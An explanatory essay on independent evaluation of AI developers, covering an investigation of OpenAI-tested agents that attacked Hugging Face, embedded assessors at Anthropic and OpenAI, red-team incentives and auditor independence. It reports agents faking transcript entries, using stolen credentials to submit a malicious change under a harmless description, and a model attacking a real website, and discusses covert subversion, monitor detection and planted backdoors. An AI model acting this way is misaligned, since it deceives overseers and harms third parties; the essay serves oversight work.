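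In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outsiders investigated the agents' behaviour and published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR employees, and Ryan Greenblatt was a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

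The assessors had seven questions to answer and no claim to verify. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the question about the test and chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13.

The agreement didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, and the investigators didn't assess them. OpenAI published a separate report on the incident, which the investigators hadn't seen beforehand. They didn't check its claims, so the existence of an independent report is no evidence that OpenAI's is accurate.

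For the two-day site visit originally planned, OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for two more days each time. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on a shared message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

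They had two sets of records, so they could use one to look for gaps in the other. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. However, most transcripts had small pieces missing, so they could see only a bit over 90% of the activity. The auditors of the invented safety test would make a similar check by comparing the list of runs with the computing bill.

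At least 96 transcripts also contained entries that the agents had faked. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out that they had missed better fakes. Because the agents under investigation had altered some of the evidence, the problem resembles the one financial auditors face when managers alter the books.

The team found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Those 700 apparently joined mainly to learn how the test would score them. The team relied heavily on AI to reach these findings. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that language models process. If the average was two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and about 65 working years to read all 1,300.

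The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the three investigators could only spot-check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

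About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the team used for its analysis, so the team was using a model to investigate its own misconduct. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of the model lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

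The team thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that no person could have done the work in six days. That seems fair. The broad findings are based on large numbers of messages and on snippets that people read, so they are more reliable than the team's impressions of why particular agents behaved as they did. A second analysis by another developer's model would have removed the worry about GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had been willing to let that model see the data.

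OpenAI didn't pay the team but supplied around $400,000 worth of computing. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, and the team paraphrased others. According to a statement at the top of the public version, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text.

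Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions. They stand by their findings, but this unusually frank admission is relevant when judging the report's tone.

In Shlegeris's terms, this was mainly evidence analysis, because the agents had already acted and OpenAI had the records. But it produced a new account of events, whereas an ordinary audit would have given a verdict on a claim. It was probably closer to an air accident investigation than to a red-team exercise or an audit.

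### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to do so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators, also called embedded assessors, work on a developer's premises and with its systems for a period instead of examining whatever documents the company sends.

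Anthropic announced its first arrangement on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

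Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. The possibility of a public dispute gives Anthropic a reason to avoid unreasonable redactions, though a dispute wouldn't settle who is right.

The terms appear to have improved during the negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or access limits.

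Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- The highest tier has similar publication rights and adds access close to an employee's. METR was the only member in October.

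SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next report, from August 2026. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

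Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help govern the company, can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the trust hadn't requested one for the August report and said that, in the trust's place, he would at least do so next time.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't examine everything at a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners with procedures established over decades, and that six people will struggle just to keep up with the internal documents.

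He is right about coverage, and METR's presence doesn't prove that a company behaves well in general. But a small team that can choose where to look may still find an important problem, and the company doesn't know in advance where the team will look. In early November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment caused concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI without human help.

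### OpenAI's November pilot

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier, smaller arrangement at OpenAI. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each had one researcher red-team the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site, and their OpenAI devices stayed in the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and released a broad summary to the public. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose whether it had.

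On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors under the title "Our first phase of embedded assessments". It said each assessor would receive what its work required from a list that included model checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the announcements at length.

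| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring again |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of a model's behaviour after training |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models to monitor training runs and correct faults |

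The four have different jobs. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and agreed limits on access. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's tests, which is close to an auditor's methodology review. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving models, though Goodfire will publish some of them.

Mowshowitz says Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Helping a company fix its models is useful, but it's a different service from telling outsiders whether the models are safe. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

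### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has the clearest auditing task of the four. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about "subversion", a model's attempts to work covertly against its developer. The claims in the table come from OpenAI and Apollo, while the evidence and difficulties listed there are based on the earlier distinctions between records and tests.

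| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training data and records of changes during training | A reward may encourage behaviour that nobody intended |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Results of tests and attacks on the models | A clean result depends on how good the attacks were |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Records of use, and behaviour that monitors flagged | The monitors may have missed an attempt |
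| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Tests with known examples of subversion | Planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones |

Checking the claim about evaluations and red teaming requires red-teaming results. Apollo could examine attacks that OpenAI or others have already made, or attack the models itself. The agreement allows for both, since OpenAI will provide its evaluation results as well as tools and computing power for independent tests. Apollo already has some experience with this work, as Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

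Much depends on what counts as "strong", as it did with "best elicitation" in the invented claim. Apollo therefore has to judge the quality of the attacks as well as their results. It also has to consider whether the models behaved well because they recognised the tests, as METR suspected with Opus 4.6.

The four claims also depend on one another. Apollo can't say much about whether models attempted subversion until it knows how likely the monitors were to catch an attempt. Suppose the monitors flagged no attempts in six months of internal use. That would be good evidence that models rarely or never tried if the monitors would catch 99% of attempts, but hardly any evidence if they would catch only 10%.

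Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, and list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

### Approved contacts and attested facts

OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. Homewood and colleagues wanted private interviews so that employees could report problems quietly, and this rule makes that harder.

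Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, and if it found one, it wouldn't need OpenAI's confirmation. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, readers might learn that the company wouldn't confirm something relevant to internal monitoring, but not that a monitor had been switched off.

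There is a sensible reason for such a rule, since employees can be mistaken and auditors shouldn't publish a casual remark as a finding. But ordinary auditors would check the remark against other evidence, and the company wouldn't normally decide whether it could appear in the report.

OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying it can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Disputes can therefore become public to some extent, as they can at Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

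Neither ITPro nor Mother Jones mentions a rule on conflicts of interest or an outside arbitrator who could overrule OpenAI on access or redactions. OpenAI chose the assessors and often approves individual members of their teams. A conflict rule would matter most for Goodfire, given the reported interest in buying it. It would also help with Apollo, which may have to judge the strength of tests it ran itself.

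### Does this amount to employee-level access?

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and many AI safety researchers told NPR that the pilot fell well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. An employee who had no Slack and could speak only to approved colleagues would find it hard to do an ordinary job, and investigating the company under those limits would be harder.

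Other critics concentrated on the scope of the work. Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and gives each assessor different terms. (Its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses.)

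Mowshowitz views the pilot more favourably, though he does not think it keeps Altman's promise. He considers the four organisations good choices and their questions valuable, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But OpenAI linked the pilot to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and left out Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat, but hopes the pilot will be a step towards fuller access.

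OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a procedure for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

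Both descriptions can be true. Access to unreleased models, training checkpoints and source code is far more than most outside testers have had, and it may be enough for Apollo to test whether monitors can detect subversion. It is much less useful for finding out what employees know but haven't written in a document that OpenAI chose to share. The lack of an agreed standard doesn't fully explain the difference from Anthropic, because METR had published its proposals a month before the pilot began, and Anthropic had already agreed to let its staff speak to METR's team as they would to colleagues.

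## What can compromise a red team's independence?

A red team can spoil its results by not trying very hard, and readers usually can't tell. Testers who break a model can show the transcript, but if they fail, readers have only their word that they tried. In a report, a determined attack that failed can look much the same as a feeble one.

Suppose a model is as likely as not to have a serious flaw. A strong team would find the flaw 90% of the time and a weak team 10% of the time, and neither team ever reports a flaw that isn't there. If p is the chance of a flaw before the test and m is the chance that the team misses it, the chance that the flaw exists after a clean result is:

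pm / (pm + 1 − p)

A clean result from the strong team lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 9%, while one from the weak team lowers it only to about 47%. A reader who thinks either team is equally likely to have done the work puts the chance at 33%. The strong team gets less credit than it deserves and the weak team gets more, so a team gains little in reputation from another two weeks of failed attacks.

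### Reasons to go easy

A red team that wants the developer to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. Lawfare, writing about cybersecurity assessments, points out that a critical report can immediately damage a relationship or lose a contract. The consequences of an overly generous report are distant and uncertain, because a break-in may never happen. A red team can also get the same effect as softening its report by stopping early, which need not be dishonest. OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers at first thought the flaws they had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker, and a team keen to please might have stopped there.

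In-house testers face even more pressure, because their own colleagues are waiting to launch the product. According to PulseAugur's *AI risk assessment*, an AI-generated summary of Shlegeris's notes, he argues that adversarial work such as red-teaming benefits most from independent third parties, who are supposed to make a genuine effort rather than "sandbag", or deliberately hold back. The summary may not reflect his exact reasoning, but the argument makes sense. The next person to read a developer's documents may notice what a careless outside reviewer missed, but a careless attack leaves much less to check, so it matters more that the attacker wants to succeed.

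Testers outside the company can still lack independence if they depend on the company. Buck Shlegeris says that Redwood doesn't rely much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten its existence. METR has more to lose. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR said its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products gave it an incentive to keep relations cordial. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

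METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. It can't easily avoid all such ties, because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Payment by the developer adds to the pressure, although OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that payment never depends on the results.

### Time, scope and version

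A developer can weaken a red team's work by limiting its time, even if the team does nothing wrong. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, and OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, then got only four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions evaluators work in, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

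Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. A team that turns down a four-day test may not get to test the model at all. If it accepts, the company can truthfully announce that outside experts examined the model.

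The Frontier Model Forum says developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This leaves the developer, which has the most to lose from a bad result, to decide when and how deeply assessors test its model. The advice is still sensible for planning, since testing a half-trained model may waste everyone's time.

Developers also influence the outcome by setting the scope of the work. In OpenAI's white paper on external red-teaming, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) discuss how to choose the team's members, how much access to give them and what guidance they need. These are legitimate decisions, and testers without guidance might spend days rediscovering known flaws. But a company that knew its chatbot became unreliable in long conversations could use them to steer testers toward short ones. Bogen therefore judges independence partly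 by whether the developer controls which systems an assessor examines, what questions they ask and what becomes public.

A team may also test a version that no customer will ever use. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged in CNBC's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'* that the company ran its own safety evaluations of o1 on near-final versions of the model. He said the later changes were too minor to make the model significantly more capable, but conceded that OpenAI had missed an opportunity to explain the difference more clearly. He may well have been right about the changes, but an outside team in that position could check this only if it also got the final version.

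### Secret methods

Red teams have good reasons to keep some of their work secret. Criminals could use a working jailbreak or detailed test questions about biological weapons. A developer could also train its next model on published questions, which would raise the model's score without making it safer.

Shlegeris calls it "auditor laundering" when an assessor publishes a conclusion but keeps its own methods or material private. As with "evidence-laundering", he doesn't mean the term as an accusation. In his list of projects, it happens only in fact generation, for example when METR and the UK's AISI test dangerous capabilities, or when red-teamers attack the classifiers that block misuse. Assessors who analyse existing evidence have no methods or material of their own to keep private, though they may have to protect the company's secrets.

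When a test is secret, readers of its results have to trust the team's competence as well as its honesty, because they can't see whether the questions were too easy or the test was broken. In 2026, one scenario built by Irregular, a firm that runs cybersecurity evaluations, had a fault. In a test for OpenAI, the environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't, and the model attacked a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target's. Irregular later traced its customers' public disclosures to the same underlying problem and notified those affected.

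SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" showing which version ran, in what configuration, who approved it and what changed. Testers who find a mistake three months later can then work out which results it affected. A receipt doesn't have to reveal dangerous material. But the testers keep it, and they have a reason not to look hard for their own mistakes. It would be safer to let a second team, bound by the same secrecy, inspect the methods.

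Secrecy isn't always necessary, either. Shlegeris lists the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek's models as a test that didn't involve laundering either the company's or the assessor's secrets.

### When alarm pays

Some testers gain more from a frightening result than from a clean one. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises a continuous stream of adversarial findings, produced with the help of more than 15,000 red-teamers, that developers can use to design guardrails. Such a firm does better if customers believe their models need constant attention. This commercial interest is not evidence that Gray Swan exaggerates, and it may make the firm's testers work harder than a team that wants to keep a developer happy.

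Developers can also benefit from alarm about their models, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. In June 2026, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, accused Anthropic of playing up its Mythos model as spectacularly better than all others. He thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding software bugs, but not an "unbeatable cyber God". He was speaking to Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, after organising an open letter against the export ban. Stamos works for an AI security start-up, so he too has a commercial interest.

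A single finding can have large consequences. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for security flaws in software, a use its safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help than other public models did. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after working with Anthropic on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts.

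Anthropic disputed the importance of the jailbreak. A transcript can show that an attack worked, and the developer can usually repeat it, so an invented failure is much easier to expose than a lazy test. But a transcript can't show how severe the failure is, because that depends on what attackers can already do by other means. Anthropic asked for a shared industry framework for rating jailbreaks. A common scale would make it harder for testers to exaggerate, but if the industry writes it, developers will set the standard for judging their own failures.

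### Who decides what becomes public

A red team's contract may restrict what it can publish. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, testers must submit their findings for review and get written approval before publishing them. The confidential information includes unreleased models and their outputs, the testers' own work product and the terms of the contract, so a team may need permission even to describe the restrictions it worked under.

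One definition in these excerpts covers any version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released. Suppose a team gets an early version of a model to plan a serious cyberattack, and OpenAI trains the behaviour away before launch. Because the early version is never released, the team can't publish the result without OpenAI's approval. Customers may not need the result, but researchers would like to know how close the company came to releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it points to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after such reviews. Those reports show that OpenAI allows publication in some cases, but they don't show what it has refused.

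METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for their pilot in July and August 2026, which found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. CNA, a Singapore news channel, reports that they published only a broad summary and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from it. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future, and UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that they never meant the pilot to be fully transparent to the public.

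These terms may be acceptable for a trial meant to show what deep access for outside researchers could look like, but a reader of the summary can't tell whether it leaves out the worst finding. METR used a simple remedy in its Frontier Risk Report, which opens by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to take METR's word for this, and a tester can make such a statement only if its contract allows it. The terms Apollo agreed with OpenAI in November are better in this respect because they let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions, according to a statement from Apollo quoted by Mowshowitz.

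### Testers without an invitation

Researchers who test a public model without asking the developer can choose their own targets and publish without approval, but they give up protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service, or suspend researchers who report flaws.

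The law protects some kinds of testing better than others. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said existing laws covered security testing of software but needed to explicitly include harms such as bias and toxic output. A researcher who gets a chatbot to leak private data may therefore have more legal protection than one who shows that it gives worse advice to women.

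A "safe harbour" is a promise to protect people who test in good faith. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, introduced one for AI. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service and support them if somebody else brings a claim.

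But the scheme is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a shop adopts it for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, a researcher who breaks the chatbot has the shop's promise but may not have one from the model's developer.

The same month, Brundage and colleagues were still urging policymakers and developers to create safe harbours. They want these to protect only testers who follow established best practices, so that victims of careless testing can still hold someone liable. This seems right for professional firms, but strict conditions could exclude amateurs, who sometimes find flaws that professionals miss.

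Protected researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that it wasn't clear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that other companies had built into their products. HackerOne has backed a proposal for a central hub that would collect reports of AI flaws and share them between organisations. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a related framework that includes a process for settling disputes over whether something is a flaw. A hub would save researchers from contacting dozens of companies, but its large collection of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for thieves.

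### Making effort visible

The easiest remedy for hidden lack of effort is for the red team to report how much work it did. It can state how many people worked for how many hours, what they spent on computing, which versions and safeguards they tested, and why they stopped. SecureBio's disclosure is a good example, because anyone can see that four days is much less than 20. But hours measure effort rather than skill, and a poor team can spend 400 of them on attacks that stopped working a year ago. Where the contract terms are confidential, a red team may also need the developer's permission to publish even its hours.

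Hiring several teams makes it harder for one lazy team to determine the result. It also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws they all missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, so it probably finds about 60% of all flaws. Its 12 flaws would then be 60% of a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so both would have missed about four.

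This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally hard to find. If both teams use the same well-known attacks, they will find the same easy flaws, and the large overlap will make it look as if few flaws remain. If neither team finds anything, there is no overlap to calculate from, so the method doesn't work for clean results, which are the hardest to interpret.

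Bounties pay testers only for finding flaws, so testers have no reason to hold back. In 2025 OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize pool for flaws in two models that anyone could download. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices*, welcomed the invitation but objected that it sought only new flaws, without making clear which ones were already known or whether OpenAI had dealt with them. The contest put little emphasis on harms such as misinformation or unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. The company offering the prize still decides which flaws count, and testers will look for the flaws that pay. If nobody claims a bounty, the model may be robust, or skilled testers may have found better-paid work.

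Planted flaws are the most direct check on a red team's effort. Someone trains a hidden weakness into a copy of the model, such as no longer refusing harmful requests when the user mentions a particular invented town. The team receives several copies without knowing which contain planted flaws, so it has to test all of them properly to avoid being caught missing one.

If a team finds all ten planted flaws, readers can be 95% confident that it would find at least about 74% of flaws of that kind (0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74). If it finds only three of the ten, its clean result on the real model is weak evidence that the model lacks such flaws.

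Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and a developer that planted them itself could choose easy ones to make its testers look good. A neutral body should therefore plant the flaws and keep the list of them. That body would need access to the model's weights or permission to train the model further, which few outsiders have. Preparing ten convincing flaws could also take longer than the four days SecureBio had for its whole assessment.

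## What can compromise an auditor's independence?

An auditor who wants to please a company rarely has to lie to do it. In the invented safety test, the company paid for 3,000 hours of processor time that none of the listed runs explained. If its engineers blamed a crashed batch, a tough auditor would ask for the crash log. A lenient one would record the explanation without checking it, and nothing in the final report would look odd. Auditors make dozens of such decisions, such as whether an error is big enough to matter. Many of these have more than one reasonable answer, so even a slight wish to keep the company happy can change the conclusion without the auditor noticing.

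### Payment and choice

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. The best-known example of this going badly is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them, hoping for AAA, the safest grade. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, recounts that if an agency employee thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency lost business immediately, while any penalty for a bad rating was perhaps a decade away and too small to threaten the firm.

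The banks had this power because they could switch to another agency. If they had been required to use a randomly assigned agency and pay the same fee whatever the rating, an analyst who refused to give an AAA would not have lost the agency a customer. The danger therefore came from letting the banks both choose and pay the agencies. The government had certified the agencies, so a licence isn't enough to protect an auditor's independence.

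Letting a developer choose its auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's safety case is poor, and each qualified auditor has a 20% chance of mistakenly finding it adequate. If the developer has to accept the first auditor it approaches, it has a 20% chance of passing. If it can privately consult five and hire the most favourable, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for auditors like this. Requiring companies to disclose every auditor they approached would also help.

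The collapse of Enron shows other threats. Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits before going bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing more than $50 million a year if it disputed the accounts. When a partner in Andersen's own standards group objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from work on Enron.

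Andersen had also done some of Enron's internal auditing, so its auditors relied on their own colleagues' checks. Many Andersen staff worked permanently in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. The case is evidence about how payment, self-review and familiarity affect independence. It is weaker evidence about shopping around, since Enron had no need to look for a more compliant auditor.

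Andersen's other clients then abandoned it, as Scholl notes, and the firm didn't survive. Fear of the same outcome should in theory keep auditors honest, but governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000, which is less than Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a single AAL-2 audit of a frontier developer.

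### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix payment and choice comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. Their experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. A random half of the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

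- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians carried out back-checks, which meant visiting a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and taking the same pollution readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system had largely failed. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine airborne dust), but the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings were just below the limit.

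Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, because the firms' skill and character were the same under both systems.

The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop relative to how widely their readings were spread. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters. Still, it means that better audits changed what the plants did as well as what the auditors reported.

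The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have removed the auditors' reason to lie but still let them put little effort into the work.

### From chimneys to language models

A regulator that copied the Gujarat scheme for AI would soon run short of auditors. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania calls the supply of evaluators "not robust enough right now", and the article reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Suppose four organisations can audit a particular developer, but one sells consulting built on its models and another has just hired two of the developer's former managers. Only two are free of these conflicts, and the developer can build friendly relations with both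 before the regulator picks one at random.

Measurement is a bigger obstacle. A technician who puts a probe in the same chimney a few days later should get roughly the same reading, and the law sets a number to compare it with. Some parts of an AI audit can be checked in a similar way. If a second team recomputes a file's hash, recounts the test runs or checks the date on a threshold and gets a different answer, somebody made a mistake. But two competent teams could honestly disagree over whether a developer's elicitation was good enough, so a back-check that contradicts the auditor's judgement doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient.

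The factories in Gujarat also had a regulator that could penalize them if an auditor accurately reported violations. AI developers often have no such regulator, and where outside audits are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the auditor it is randomly assigned can refuse access.

Back-checks are the easiest part to transfer because they don't require a large pool of auditors or a new way of paying them. Suppose an auditor skips 20 of an audit's 200 checks but records them as done. If a second team repeats 10 of the 200 at random, it has about a 66% chance of picking at least one that was skipped. The second team does only a twentieth of the work, and an auditor who expects a back-check has a good reason not to skip any checks. This works for checks that have a right answer. For matters of judgement, the second team could at least read the first team's notes and report whether it would have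 reached the same conclusion.

### Who pays AI assessors now

METR has gone further than most to avoid depending on developers' money. It takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which rules out some of the richest people who care about its work. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office.

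METR doesn't seem to need them. On August 14, 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. According to CNBC, its contributions for all of 2024 came to $13.6 million.

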